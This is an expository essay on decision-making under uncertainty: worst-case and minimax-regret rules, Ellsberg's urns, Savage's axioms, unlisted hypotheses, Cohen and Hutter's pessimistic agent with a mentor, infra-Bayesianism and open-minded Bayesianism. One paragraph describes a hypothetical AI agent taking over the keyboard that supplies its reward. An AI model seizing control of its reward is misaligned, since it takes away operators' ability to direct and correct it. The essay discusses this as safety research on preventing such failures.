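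The agent must be able to randomise. Suppose an inspector will open the new machine, and the agent can choose a ticket that pays 3 if the machine is sound, a ticket that pays 3 if it is faulty, or a guaranteed 1. Each ticket pays nothing in the worst case, so a worst-case agent without a coin takes the 1. This is not optimal under any prior, because the expected values of the two tickets add up to 3, so at least one is worth 1.5 or more. If the agent can pick its ticket by tossing a fair coin, it gets 1.5 on average whatever the inspector finds. Tossing the coin is then the worst-case choice, and it is also Bayes-optimal for a prior of one half.

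The theorem also applies to regret, with the opponent trying to maximise the agent's regret. The least favourable prior in the workshop is then exactly 1/10.2, because both machines have an expected regret of 0.902 at that probability. An agent with this prior is indifferent between the machines and between all ways of randomising over them. The minimax-regret choice, using the new machine one time in ten, is optimal for this agent, but so is always using the new machine. The prior therefore doesn't explain why the agent would make the minimax-regret choice.

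A policy is admissible if no alternative does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one. By Wald's complete class theorem, when there are finitely many hypotheses and actions and the agent can randomise, every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior, whichever rule the agent used to choose it.

A graph shows why, with each policy plotted by its payoff if the machine is sound and its payoff if the machine is faulty. The old machine is at (1, 1) and the new one at (2, −8.2), and randomising between them gives the points on the straight line joining them. For a given prior, policies with equal expected payoff lie on parallel lines, and an expected-value agent chooses a policy on the highest line that touches the available set. Randomising makes that set convex, so every policy on its upper right-hand edge is optimal for some prior. A smooth-model agent that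 refuses the new machine when its honest probability of a fault is 2 per cent thus makes the same choice as an expected-value agent whose probability is 20 per cent.

The result is weaker with infinitely many hypotheses. Suppose an agent estimates a length, which could be any real number, from a few readings with normally distributed errors of known spread, and its loss is the square of its error. The average of the readings is admissible and has the smallest worst-case loss, but no prior makes it Bayes-optimal. It is only the limit of the best estimates under flatter and flatter priors, and a perfectly flat prior over all real numbers is not a probability distribution.

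A bent utility function can also imitate a cautious rule. Strzalecki relies on an identity for Hansen and Sargent's rule:

$$\min_p \Big[\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) + \theta R(p\,\|\,q)\Big] = -\theta \ln \sum_s q(s)\,e^{-u(f(s))/\theta}$$

The right-hand side ranks options in the same order as ordinary expected utility with the unaltered prior *q* and the more curved utility function −e^(−*u*/θ). Here θ corresponds to 1/*k*, which is why θ = 10 and *k* = 0.1 gave the same value for the new machine. Strzalecki points out that if every state fixes the payoff with certainty, nobody can distinguish the agent that fears a wrong model from an expected-utility agent with the more curved function. He also proves that relative entropy is the only distance penalty that gives a rule one can rewrite in this way.

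Hansen and Sargent's agent treats known odds differently from an expected-utility agent with the same curve. Under the hypothesis that a machine is faulty, it has an accident on 1 use in 10. Hansen and Sargent's agent first averages over those odds, which gives −8.2 for a faulty machine, and then applies the curve. With θ at 10, it values the new machine at 1.65. The expected-utility agent applies the curve directly to the loss of 100 and values the new machine at about −38. If a faulty machine simply lost 8.2 on every use, both agents would value the new machine at 1.65.

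### Ellsberg's urns and the swap test

One can test whether an agent's caution comes from a prior by changing which outcome pays while leaving the unknown fact the same. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) provides the classic cases. One urn contains 50 black and 50 red balls. Another contains 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportion. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from the chosen urn has the winning colour. Gilboa and Schmeidler report that people are indifferent between the colours in either urn but would rather bet on the urn with the known proportion.

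Grau-Moya and colleagues swap the winning colour in a choice between two urns to show that one biased prior cannot explain ambiguity aversion. Suppose drawing a black ball pays $100 and half the balls in the known urn are black, so a draw from it is worth $50 on average. An expected-value agent that thinks 40 per cent of the balls in the unknown urn are black values that urn at $40 and chooses the known one. If red wins instead, the agent has learned nothing new about the unknown urn, so it must think that 60 per cent of the balls are red. It now values that urn at $60 and switches to it, whereas an ambiguity-averse agent chooses the known urn both times.

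| Chooser | Unknown urn if black wins | Unknown urn if red wins | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prior, 40% black | $40 | $60 | Known, then unknown |
| Worst case, 30% to 70% black | $30 | $30 | Known both times |
| Hurwicz, any mixture possible, 0.4 on the best case | $40 | $40 | Known both times |
| Smooth model, 25 or 75 black balls equally likely, φ a square root | $46.65 | $46.65 | Known both times |
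| Penalty for distance, 50% black as reference, θ = 100 | $38 | $38 | Known both times |

An agent that puts the chance of black at exactly one half is indifferent between the urns, so it might happen to take the known one twice. If the prize on the unknown urn is raised to $101, this agent values that urn at $50.50 and takes it whichever colour wins, while the worst-case agent in the table would take it only if the prize exceeded $166.

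Minimax regret produces Ellsberg's pattern in only some versions of the problem. Suppose the agent must bet on black and can choose only between the known urn and the unknown one, which could hold any mixture. Each bet then has a largest regret of $50, so the agent is indifferent. If the agent can also choose the colour, a bet on the known urn still has a largest regret of $50, but a bet on the unknown urn has a largest regret of $100, because that urn might contain only the other colour. The agent then prefers the known urn.

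Not every group of people chooses as Ellsberg expected. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the odds at which their subjects became indifferent between risky and ambiguous bets on an urn of this kind, and found that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon. This bears on how common the pattern is, but the logical difference between one prior and a cautious rule would remain even if nobody showed it.

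Ellsberg described people in these situations as acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate, without actually expecting the worst. A pessimistic prior that imitated them would have to change with the bet, because the worst case is an urn with few black balls when black wins and an urn with few red ones when red wins. The worst-case agent in the table acts as if 30 per cent of the balls were black when black wins and 70 per cent when red wins. For Hansen and Sargent's agent, the figures are 27 and 73 per cent. The prior that imitates a cautious rule therefore depends on the payoffs as well as on what the agent knows, and no single prior reproduces both choices.

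A designer might run into this difference in the workshop. Suppose the designer installs the 20 per cent prior to keep the agent from using the new machine, but the agent can also send the machine back to its maker. Sending it back gains 6 if it is faulty and costs 1 if it is sound, while leaving it in the corner is worth 0 either way. At the honest estimate of 2 per cent, sending it back is worth −0.86, so the designer would want the agent to leave it. At 20 per cent, sending it back is worth 0.4, so the prior that stops the agent from using the machine also makes it too quick to get rid of it. An agent that applies the worst-case rule to "sound" and "faulty" leaves the machine where it is, because the worst result of sending it back is −1 and the worst result of leaving it is 0.

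The worst-case agent earns less on average by always choosing the known urn. Suppose a fair coin decides which colour wins, and the unknown urn pays $101. Someone who takes the unknown urn whichever way the coin lands will average $50.50 whatever the urn contains, because every ball wins on one side of the coin. An agent that applies the worst-case rule after the toss refuses the unknown urn both times and averages $50. This policy does worse under every hypothesis, so it is inadmissible and no prior could make it optimal. If the same agent had to commit before the toss, it would take the unknown urn. This reversal is a small example of the inconsistency over time that affects worst-case agents more generally.

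This argument assumes that the winning colour is independent of the urn's contents. If the person offering the bet can look inside first and then name the scarcer colour, the chance of winning from the unknown urn is never above one half and may be far below it. It is then reasonable to refuse a slightly larger prize for betting on that urn. An expected-value agent could reach the same answer, but only if it had thought of a hypothesis about the person's motives.

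### Whether such choices are rational

The main argument that ambiguity-averse choices are mistakes rests on Savage's second axiom, P2, often called the sure-thing principle. Under P2, if two options have the same result whenever some event occurs, that result should not affect which one the agent prefers. Ellsberg's single-urn problem tests this principle with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion.

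| Bet | Wins on | Lowest possible chance of winning | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | Blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| Not-blue | Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Not-red | Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

An ambiguity-averse chooser prefers "red" to "blue", and "not-red" to "not-blue", because the preferred bets have known odds. But "red" and "blue" both lose on yellow, and changing them to win on yellow turns "red" into "not-blue" and "blue" into "not-red". According to P2, someone who prefers "red" to "blue" should therefore prefer "not-blue" to "not-red". No assignment of probabilities fits both of the chooser's preferences, because the first requires blue to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely.

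Klibanoff and colleagues accept that the case for violating P2 here is debatable, though they think many people would stand by their choices after deliberation. Ambiguity aversion does not always conflict with the axiom. Strzalecki proves that, within a broad family of rules with penalties of the Hansen and Sargent type, the rules that satisfy P2 are exactly those that use relative entropy. An agent that uses relative entropy and has a reference probability for each colour would not make both choices in the single-urn problem, but it would still prefer the known urn in the two-urn problem because it treats stated odds differently from its own estimates.

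Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler give the fullest defence of the cautious chooser in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009). They imagine a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites" and ask how likely it is that all cydophines are abordites. A listener who has no idea whether these are enzymes, grammatical structures or mathematical objects can pick any probability without contradicting themselves. One half is no more neutral than the different answer they would get by dividing the probability equally among four possible relations between the two classes. Gilboa and colleagues consider it irrational to choose such a number arbitrarily and then insist that it is the probability.

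Gilboa and colleagues point out that Savage's axioms secure internal coherence but do not address whether beliefs cohere with evidence. Someone who starts with zero probability that smoking is dangerous can satisfy every axiom and never change their mind. If rationality also requires beliefs to have some justification, that requirement can conflict with the axioms. In one of their examples, a health official must decide on a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, with unknown probabilities for both. The official could invent a prior, fall back on common practice, or plan for the worst case. Gilboa and colleagues grant that the worst-case rule violates P2, an axiom they find appealing, and conclude that such a problem may have no perfectly rational answer.

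They also find P2 less compelling in the two-urn problem than in the single-urn one. In the single-urn problem, the relevant event is that the ball is yellow, which the chooser can check afterwards. With two urns, applying P2 requires an event such as "one urn gives black and the other red". The chooser draws from only one urn, so never learns whether this event happened. Only four bets are on offer, but Savage's framework requires a ranking of all sixteen that one could define on the combined results. The workshop resembles the two-urn problem, since an agent that spends the day at the old machine does not learn what the new one would have done. This weakens the case for imposing P2 on the agent but does not show which rule should replace expected value.

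Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue against accepting Ellsberg's choices as rational because doing so commits the theorist to accepting behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as letting irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision or preferring not to receive information. They also object to calling the mathematical objects in these models "beliefs". In their *Rejoinder* (2009), they nevertheless credit their critics with exposing a real gap in Bayesian method, which does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them.

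For a single choice, the argument against invented priors seems strong, but it does not favour the worst-case rule over other rules. The health official could equally use Hurwicz's rule or minimise regret. The philosopher John Rawls gave conditions that do favour the worst-case rule, and Sunstein applies them to regulation, including that of artificial intelligence. The conditions are that the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for anything above what the cautious option guarantees, and faces outcomes under the alternatives that are hardly acceptable. In an example Sunstein takes from another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, option A leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Most people with no idea of the odds would choose B, and it is hard to call them unreasonable.

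Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which brings back some judgement of likelihood. Someone who knew that A had a 99.99999 per cent chance of paying $100 might well choose it. Whether Rawls's conditions support refusal also depends heavily on the size of the possible gain. If a sound machine pays 2 and the old one pays 1, it may be sensible to give up the difference to avoid a possible loss of 100. If a sound machine pays a thousand per use, the agent gives up a great deal by refusing it, and Rawls's conditions no longer support refusal, although the worst-case rule still requires it.

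## Failures that nobody listed in advance

Both kinds of caution work on hypotheses the agent already has. Suppose the designer of the workshop agent gives it only the hypotheses "sound" and "faulty", but the new machine has the dormant fault described earlier, which causes an accident only at full speed. The designer never thought of this fault, so the agent has no hypothesis that describes it.

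### Why zero stays at zero

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability, so no observation can raise a probability of zero. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, note that a standard Bayesian gives zero probability to any hypothesis formulated after learning starts, since it was not in the original set.

More pessimism about the listed hypotheses doesn't help. Suppose the agent starts 99.99 per cent sure of an ordinary fault. At full speed a sound machine yields 3, and the agent assumes that a faulty one again has an accident one time in ten and otherwise yields 3. After 101 uneventful uses at normal speed, the agent puts the chance of a fault at about 19 per cent, low enough to make full speed worth more than the old machine. It runs the new machine at full speed and has the accident. It then becomes certain that the machine has an ordinary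 fault, because a sound machine never has accidents and the agent has no other explanation.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) give a similar example in *New Theory about Old Evidence*. A food inspector believes that a dish has a 1 per cent chance of carrying Salmonella if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it does not. She tests five dishes and all five are positive. The probability of this result is 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for a careless one. If she began with even odds, she is now 99.99997 per cent sure that the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case every test would be positive. This explains her results far better than carelessness does, but the standard rules leave its probability at zero.

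The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended reserving the probabilities 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths, advice he called Cromwell's rule. An agent can follow this rule only for hypotheses it can represent. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy explained that an agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each of them must be simpler than the agent itself. The world contains the agent and much else, so it is too complex to be one of them. In Kosoy's view, Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple, because they give that claim a probability of 1.

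Realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, is therefore false for any agent of practical size in the real world. The consequences vary. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* considers an agent that assumes it is watching a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. If the tosses alternate between heads and tails, the agent's forecast settles at one half, which is wrong but usable. If they come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails), the forecast never settles. At the end of each run, the agent gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that just came up, which will not appear at all in the next run.

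The worst-case rule also misses failures that nobody listed, because it takes a minimum over only the hypotheses in the agent's set. In the workshop, the worst-case agent avoids the dormant fault only by luck, because the possibility of an ordinary fault keeps it away from the new machine. But the same rule keeps it at the old machine, which gives a reward of 1 under both hypotheses. If the old machine's wiring is wearing through and will start a fire, the agent will keep using the machine until the fire starts, because neither hypothesis includes it. The rule favours actions for which the agent's hypotheses contain no bad result, whether because those actions are safe or because nobody has thought about how they could fail.

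### Cohen and Hutter's agent, step by step

Cohen and Hutter designed their pessimistic agent to avoid failures that its designers cannot describe. It considers a vast class of hypotheses, such as every world-model that a computer program could represent, rather than a short list. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent also has a mentor, a person or policy already known to be safe, who can choose an action for it. At each step the agent does the following.

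1. It updates its posterior over the world-models by Bayes' rule.
2. It forms its uncertainty set from the most probable world-models, as before, stopping when their total weight exceeds a fixed fraction β.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest expected future reward over that set is highest. That lowest figure is the policy's pessimistic value.
4. It decides whether to ask the mentor. To do this it draws one world-model at random from its posterior, and one account of how the mentor behaves from a separate posterior. It computes what the mentor would earn if both were true. If that exceeds the agent's own pessimistic value plus a random positive amount, or if its own pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

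The agent has a mentor because an agent that assumes the worst will not explore. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent asking the mentor falls to zero over time.

### Avoiding an event that nobody described

Their main safety result, the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem, is that for any event *E*, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to make *E* happen for the first time. Formally, *E* is a set of histories that end in an action, such as all those in which somebody has just run the new machine at full speed.

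The proof uses the copy of the true hypothesis described earlier, which pays nothing for ever once *E* happens. Call the truth μ, with prior weight *w*(μ), and the copy μ_*E*, and let *c_E* be the copy's prior weight divided by the truth's. Evidence does not change the odds between them before *E* happens, so after any history *h* without *E* their posterior weights satisfy

$$w(\mu_E \mid h) = c_E\, w(\mu \mid h)$$

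The hypotheses outside the agent's uncertainty set have a total weight less than 1 − β, so any single hypothesis with at least that much weight must be inside the set. If *c_E w*(μ|*h*) is greater than 1 − β, the copy is therefore in the set.

If a policy's next action would cause *E*, the policy earns zero from then on under the copy. No reward can be lower, so its pessimistic value is zero. The agent instead follows a policy with a positive pessimistic value, or asks the mentor if there is none. Either way, the agent itself does not choose to cause *E*.

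The argument fails only if the truth's posterior weight drops so low that the copy falls out of the set. Cohen and Hutter limit this risk with the inequality mentioned earlier, by which the weight of a true hypothesis has at most a 1 in *c* chance of ever falling to 1/*c* of its starting value. They compare the inverse of that weight to a share price that is not expected to rise. If the price multiplied by *c* more often than one time in *c*, a trader could profit on average by buying the share and selling whenever that happened. Setting *c* to *c_E w*(μ)/(1 − β) gives the theorem's bound:

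$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Suppose the truth has a prior weight of 0.5 and the copy has a ten-millionth of that weight, so that *c_E* is 10⁻⁷. To keep the chance of failure to at most 1 per cent, the designer needs 1 − β to be 0.01 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.5, which is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The agent must then cover 99.99999995 per cent of its posterior. With β at 0.99, the formula gives an upper bound of 200,000 on the chance of failure, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

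| Copy's weight relative to the truth, *c_E* | Prior weight of the truth, *w*(μ) | Largest 1 − β that holds failure to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁵ |

The last row is closer to what a designer would face, since a very large class leaves little prior weight for any one hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose every action for a long time at the start, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. This could give the true hypothesis quite a large weight.

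The 1 per cent covers every event with a *c_E* of at least 10⁻⁷ at once. The risks for separate events do not add up, because all their copies stay in the set together unless the truth's weight drops too far. In a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of program, a *c_E* of 10⁻⁷ means the event takes about 23 extra bits to specify. More complicated disasters need a β even closer to 1.

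The copy would barely affect an expected-value agent with the same posterior. Suppose that causing *E* actually leads to a future worth 0.6 and the best alternative is worth 0.5. The copy reduces the expected value of causing *E* from 0.6 to about 0.59999994, so the agent still causes *E*. It would hold back only if the advantage of causing *E* were less than about 0.00000005. Earlier, a dormant fault with a probability of a few per cent was enough to stop an expected-value agent, because the possible loss was large compared with the gain. A probability of one in ten million would not be enough. The copy's weight makes no difference to the pessimistic agent as long as the copy stays in the set.

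Cohen and Hutter suggest that pessimism might prevent an agent from seizing control of its own reward, a failure that worries AI researchers. Suppose an operator types in the agent's reward on a keyboard. Two hypotheses fit the record equally well: the reward is whatever number somebody enters, or it reflects how satisfied the operator is. A Bayesian agent might find it worthwhile to take over the keyboard to learn which is true. A pessimistic agent that includes both hypotheses values the takeover at no more than it is worth under the second, which is presumably little. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument only as informal motivation.

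### What the theorem assumes

Even with the theorem, the worst-case rule cannot detect what its set omits. The theorem requires the class of hypotheses to contain, for every relevant event *E*, a copy of the truth in which *E* ends all reward. Cohen and Hutter meet this requirement by including every world-model within some limit on computing time and memory. If a program can recognise *E* with little enough computation, then a program that simulates the true world and also watches for *E* stays within the limit and belongs to the class. The designer doesn't have to describe *E* or even be able to recognise it. But if the class contains only "sound" and "faulty", it contains no such copies, and the agent has no protection.

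The proof also requires the class to contain the true world-model. Cohen and Hutter regard this assumption as harmless if the class includes every world-model that a program could represent, and it is weak in that case. But no one can compute the posterior over such a class, and they acknowledge that their agent is tractable only when its class is very simple. A class small enough to use will probably leave out the true world-model, for the reasons Kosoy gives, and then the proof no longer applies. Cohen and Hutter hope that workable approximations will keep some of the protection. They may, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

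Choosing β is difficult in practice because the bound depends on the prior weight of the true world and on *c_E*, and a designer who does not know the true world or the event in question cannot calculate either. The designer can only decide how complicated an event to guard against and assume a lower limit for the true world's weight.

The guarantee covers only the agent's own choices, so the mentor must be trustworthy. If the mentor runs the machine at full speed, the event has happened and the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same. A corollary states that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the true rewards never fall to zero, although the agent considers this possible. Without that assumption, the agent might keep asking the mentor forever.

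The agent can still do better than its mentor by choosing better among the mentor's actions. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives a reward of 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

For more complex worlds, Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent with β at 0.99 would outperform people, because people often miss patterns that their observations make 99 per cent certain. This is plausible, but an agent with β at 0.9999999995 may decline to act on such patterns. So the agent they expect to be useful is much less cautious than the one the bound protects in the example above. Its caution also applies to any new event, good or bad.

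### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework that Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, drops the requirement that some hypothesis describe the whole world correctly. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must assign a probability to every result of every action, including actions nobody has thought about. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some of these probabilities unspecified, because it is the set of all complete accounts that fit a partial description.

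On AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence of bits in which the even-numbered bits are all zero and the odd-numbered bits may be anything. If the even-numbered bits are fair coin flips instead, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions over the sequence that make each even-numbered bit fair and independent of every bit before it. Some of these distributions make the odd-numbered bits all ones, and others make them follow a rule too complicated for any computer.

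Suppose the agent can buy a ticket on each bit in turn. Each ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the bit is a one. On an even-numbered bit, the expected profit is 0.1 under every distribution in the set, so the agent buys. On an odd-numbered bit, the lowest expected profit is −0.4, so it declines. A Bayesian who averaged over the set would have to assign a probability to each odd-numbered bit and bet accordingly.

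*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows how such an average can be exploited. An opponent called Omega, who is very good at predicting people, has two yes-or-no questions. Each has an even chance of "yes", independently of the other. Omega asks one of them, and the player may refuse to bet, or may answer and win $1.10 if right or lose $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answer has no bearing on which question Omega asks. He thinks he has an even chance of winning and accepts. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so in the other three quarters Omega can pick one he will get wrong. His expected result is

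$$\tfrac14 \times 1.10 - \tfrac34 \times 1 = -0.475$$

The other player, Ingrid, is infra-Bayesian. Her hypothesis fixes the probabilities of the answers but allows Omega any method of choosing a question. Any bet she could make loses in the worst case, so she refuses to bet. Bob could also protect himself if he had a hypothesis in which Omega anticipates his answers. But if he gave that hypothesis zero probability, no number of losses would raise it.

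The same approach could protect the workshop agent from the dormant fault. Its designer could install the hypothesis "the new machine never has an accident at normal speed", which specifies a payoff of 2 at that speed and nothing about other speeds. If the payoff from an accident can be no lower than −100, the worst case at full speed is −100, and an agent with only this hypothesis stays at normal speed. The designer doesn't need to imagine a fault triggered by speed, only to avoid making claims about speeds that nobody has tested.

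An infra-Bayesian agent usually has many partial hypotheses and a prior over them. Write *H_i* for each set and *w_i* for its prior weight. Before any evidence comes in, the agent chooses the policy π that achieves

$$\max_\pi \sum_i w_i \min_{\mu \in H_i} V(\pi, \mu)$$

where *V*(π, μ) is the expected payoff of π if μ is true. The agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and a weighted average across them. If every *H_i* contains a single complete account, this is ordinary expected value. If there is only one *H_i*, it is the worst-case rule. (Updating on evidence is more complicated and needs a rule of its own.)

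The average brings back some of the dependence on prior weights. Suppose the workshop agent gives weight *w* to the partial hypothesis above and the rest to "sound at every speed". Full speed is then worth 3(1 − *w*) − 100*w*, and normal speed is worth 2. The agent stays at normal speed only if *w* exceeds 1/103, or about 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter's agent would take account of a hypothesis with far less weight if β were high enough. The designer of an infra-Bayesian agent therefore still has to give enough weight to hypotheses that leave the results of untested actions open.

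### Does the agent also lack the true worst case?

An agent that has never thought of a disaster knows neither its true worst case nor its true average, so taking the minimum over its hypotheses would seem to be just as unreliable as taking the average. If the agent tried to include everything imaginable, it would have to consider that any action, even standing still, might blow up the building.

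Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over partial hypotheses and takes the worst case only within each one, not over the whole world. One of those hypotheses may be that explosions are rare, and an agent that learns this will plan accordingly. The agent is then pessimistic only about what it cannot learn. A hypothesis under which anything might follow from any action does not affect the agent's choices, because it gives every action the same worst case and so lowers all their values equally.

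The reply also means that the agent needs only a set containing the true world, which it could never describe in full. The set "even-numbered bits are fair" contains the true world as long as those bits really are fair, however complicated the rest may be. The lowest expected payoff over that set is then a guaranteed minimum. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa jokingly call whatever picks the worst case "Murphy", and note that an agent that isn't facing an adversary will do better than this minimum.

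*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) applies this idea to bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. It compares the learner's payoff with the payoff that the true partial hypothesis guarantees, whereas other work usually compares the learner with the best action for the true environment. In the ticket example, the guaranteed payoff is 0.1 for each even-numbered bit and nothing for the odd-numbered ones, even if the odd-numbered bits are all 1 and buying every ticket would have paid more.

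Kosoy's reply seems right, because a designer can more easily be correct about a few things than list everything that might go wrong. But the guarantee disappears if the partial hypothesis is false. If the new machine suffers from metal fatigue after ten thousand uses, "never has an accident at normal speed" is wrong, and the agent will be using the machine when it fails.

Irreversible mistakes raise a separate problem. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two environments in which the agent's first move sends it permanently to heaven or hell, and the move that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other. No policy does well in both, and the agent cannot find out which environment it is in until it has made that move. Neither Bayesian nor infra-Bayesian theory explains well what to do in such cases. Cohen and Hutter's mentor is one way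 around the problem, because the mentor may already know which move is safe.

### Leaving room for new hypotheses

Bayesians have also tried to fix the problem without giving up expected value. *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces part of a discussion of it among statisticians. George Barnard argued that a hypothesis must be well defined before anyone can use it to compute the probability of data. Lindley replied that posterior probabilities only compare the hypotheses people have suggested so far, and that if somebody thinks of a brilliant new one tomorrow, "of course we bring it in". Maurice Bartlett objected that this would be inconsistent.

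The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that the agent keep a catch-all hypothesis, meaning "none of the above". Wenmackers and Romeijn formalize this idea as open-minded Bayesianism. When somebody formulates a new hypothesis, the agent takes some of the catch-all's prior probability and assigns it to the new one. The probabilities of the older hypotheses keep the same ratios. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all's probability appears in every calculation as an unknown symbol. In the "silent" version, the agent leaves that probability out and treats all its probabilities as conditional on the current list.

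The food inspector can now consider whether her strips are contaminated. If she gives that hypothesis a prior of 1 per cent and divides the rest equally between the careful and careless kitchens, her five positive results raise its probability to 98.4 per cent.

Open-minded Bayesianism does not make an agent cautious before anyone has thought of the danger. Wenmackers and Romeijn hold that we can't say what probabilities the catch-all assigns to evidence, and presumably we can't say what payoffs it assigns to actions either. A designer could stipulate a payoff of −100 under the catch-all, but if that payoff applied to every action, it would cancel out of every comparison. If it applied only to untested actions, the catch-all would become an ordinary pessimistic hypothesis, and the designer would have to decide how likely it was. The silent version ignores the catch-all when evaluating actions,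 so until somebody suggests the dormant fault, it recommends full speed, as the standard Bayesian does.

Adding hypotheses later also has a drawback. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that none of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions keeps the standard Bayesian's guarantee of converging on the truth if new hypotheses can keep arriving without end. People can keep proposing false hypotheses tailored to fit past data. Suppose a coin is fair and the agent gives that hypothesis a prior of one half. After 20 tosses, somebody proposes a hypothesis that made exactly those results certain, and the agent gives it a prior of 0.001. The fair coin had less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing that sequence, so the new hypothesis ends up nearly 2,100 times as probable as the truth. If its next forecast is badly wrong, the agent's forecast will be too. The new hypothesis then loses most of its probability,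 but another tailored hypothesis can take its place.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair gives new hypotheses no credit for explaining old data. The agent treats a new hypothesis as though it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the agent itself did, and takes the hypothesis's prior from a limited reserve of probability. If the true hypothesis is on the list or joins it later, the agent's forecasts of the next observation converge on the truth with probability 1, even if the agent keeps adding false hypotheses. But the food inspector loses the advantage Wenmackers and Romeijn wanted to give her. Her five positive tests no longer support the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated, so she would have to test more dishes before believing it.

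None of these repairs explains where the new hypothesis comes from. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that people usually start looking for one when the evidence is very improbable under every hypothesis they have, as it was for the inspector. A designer could have the agent stop and ask for help whenever all its hypotheses predict badly. This would catch strips that turn every test positive, but it would not catch the dormant fault in time, because at normal speed the machine behaves exactly like a sound one.

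## Whether a worst-case agent can learn, and what its caution costs

Whether a worst-case agent learns depends on what its uncertainty set contains and how it revises that set, since the worst-case rule only turns the set into a choice. An agent whose set contains only "sound" and "faulty" still refuses the new machine after watching a colleague run it a thousand times without an accident. But this example doesn't show that evidence can reduce caution only when the caution is in the prior.

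### Updating each member of the set

The most direct method is to apply Bayes' rule separately to every prior in the set. Suppose the set contains every fault probability from 1 to 99 per cent. The prior that started at 99 per cent always gives the highest fault probability, so the agent accepts the new machine after 65 uneventful uses, just as an expected-value agent with that prior would. By then the probabilities range from 0.001 to 9.5 per cent. If they had started between 1 and 15 per cent, five uneventful uses would have been enough.

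In 2002, Massimo Marinacci proved a general result of this kind for an agent that repeatedly draws a ball from the same urn and puts it back. If every prior in the set gives the true composition at least some minimum probability, they all come to concentrate on it and the ambiguity disappears. *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models* (Marinacci and Massari, 2019) extends the result to agents whose hypotheses don't include the truth. In one of its examples, the agent believes that either one third or two thirds of the balls in an urn are white. One of the agent's priors treats the two possibilities as equally likely, and the other gives two thirds a probability of 75 per cent. If the true fraction is three fifths, both priors settle on two thirds, because that fits the draws better. The ambiguity disappears even though the agent's answer is wrong, so its disappearance is no sign that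 the agent has found the truth.

Ambiguity can persist when the data never favour one hypothesis. If the draws alternate between white and red, the agent's two hypotheses fit the data equally well after every even number of draws, so its two forecasts for white return to their starting values of 50 and 58 per cent.

Ambiguity can also persist about things the agent never observes. Marinacci and Massari describe an urn with three colours, where two hypotheses agree about the first colour and disagree about the other two. If only the first colour ever appears, the agent's priors continue to assign different probabilities to the others. Ambiguity about the workshop's dormant fault can persist in the same way, because only full speed would reveal the fault.

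### Discarding members that fit badly

If a set of priors contains "faulty" as a bare hypothesis, one of its members is certain of the fault, and Bayes' rule cannot change that member. *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) lets the agent drop such members. After each observation, the agent calculates the probability each member gave to all the observations so far. It drops any member whose probability is less than a fraction α of the highest, then applies the worst-case rule to the rest.

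After *n* uneventful uses, the record has probability 1 under "sound" and 0.9^*n* under "faulty". If α is 0.1, the agent drops "faulty" after 22 uses and accepts the machine. If α is 0.001, this takes 66 uses, and if α is 0, it never happens. The agent repeats the test on the full record each time, so a dropped member can come back. For example, one accident would rule out "sound" and restore "faulty".

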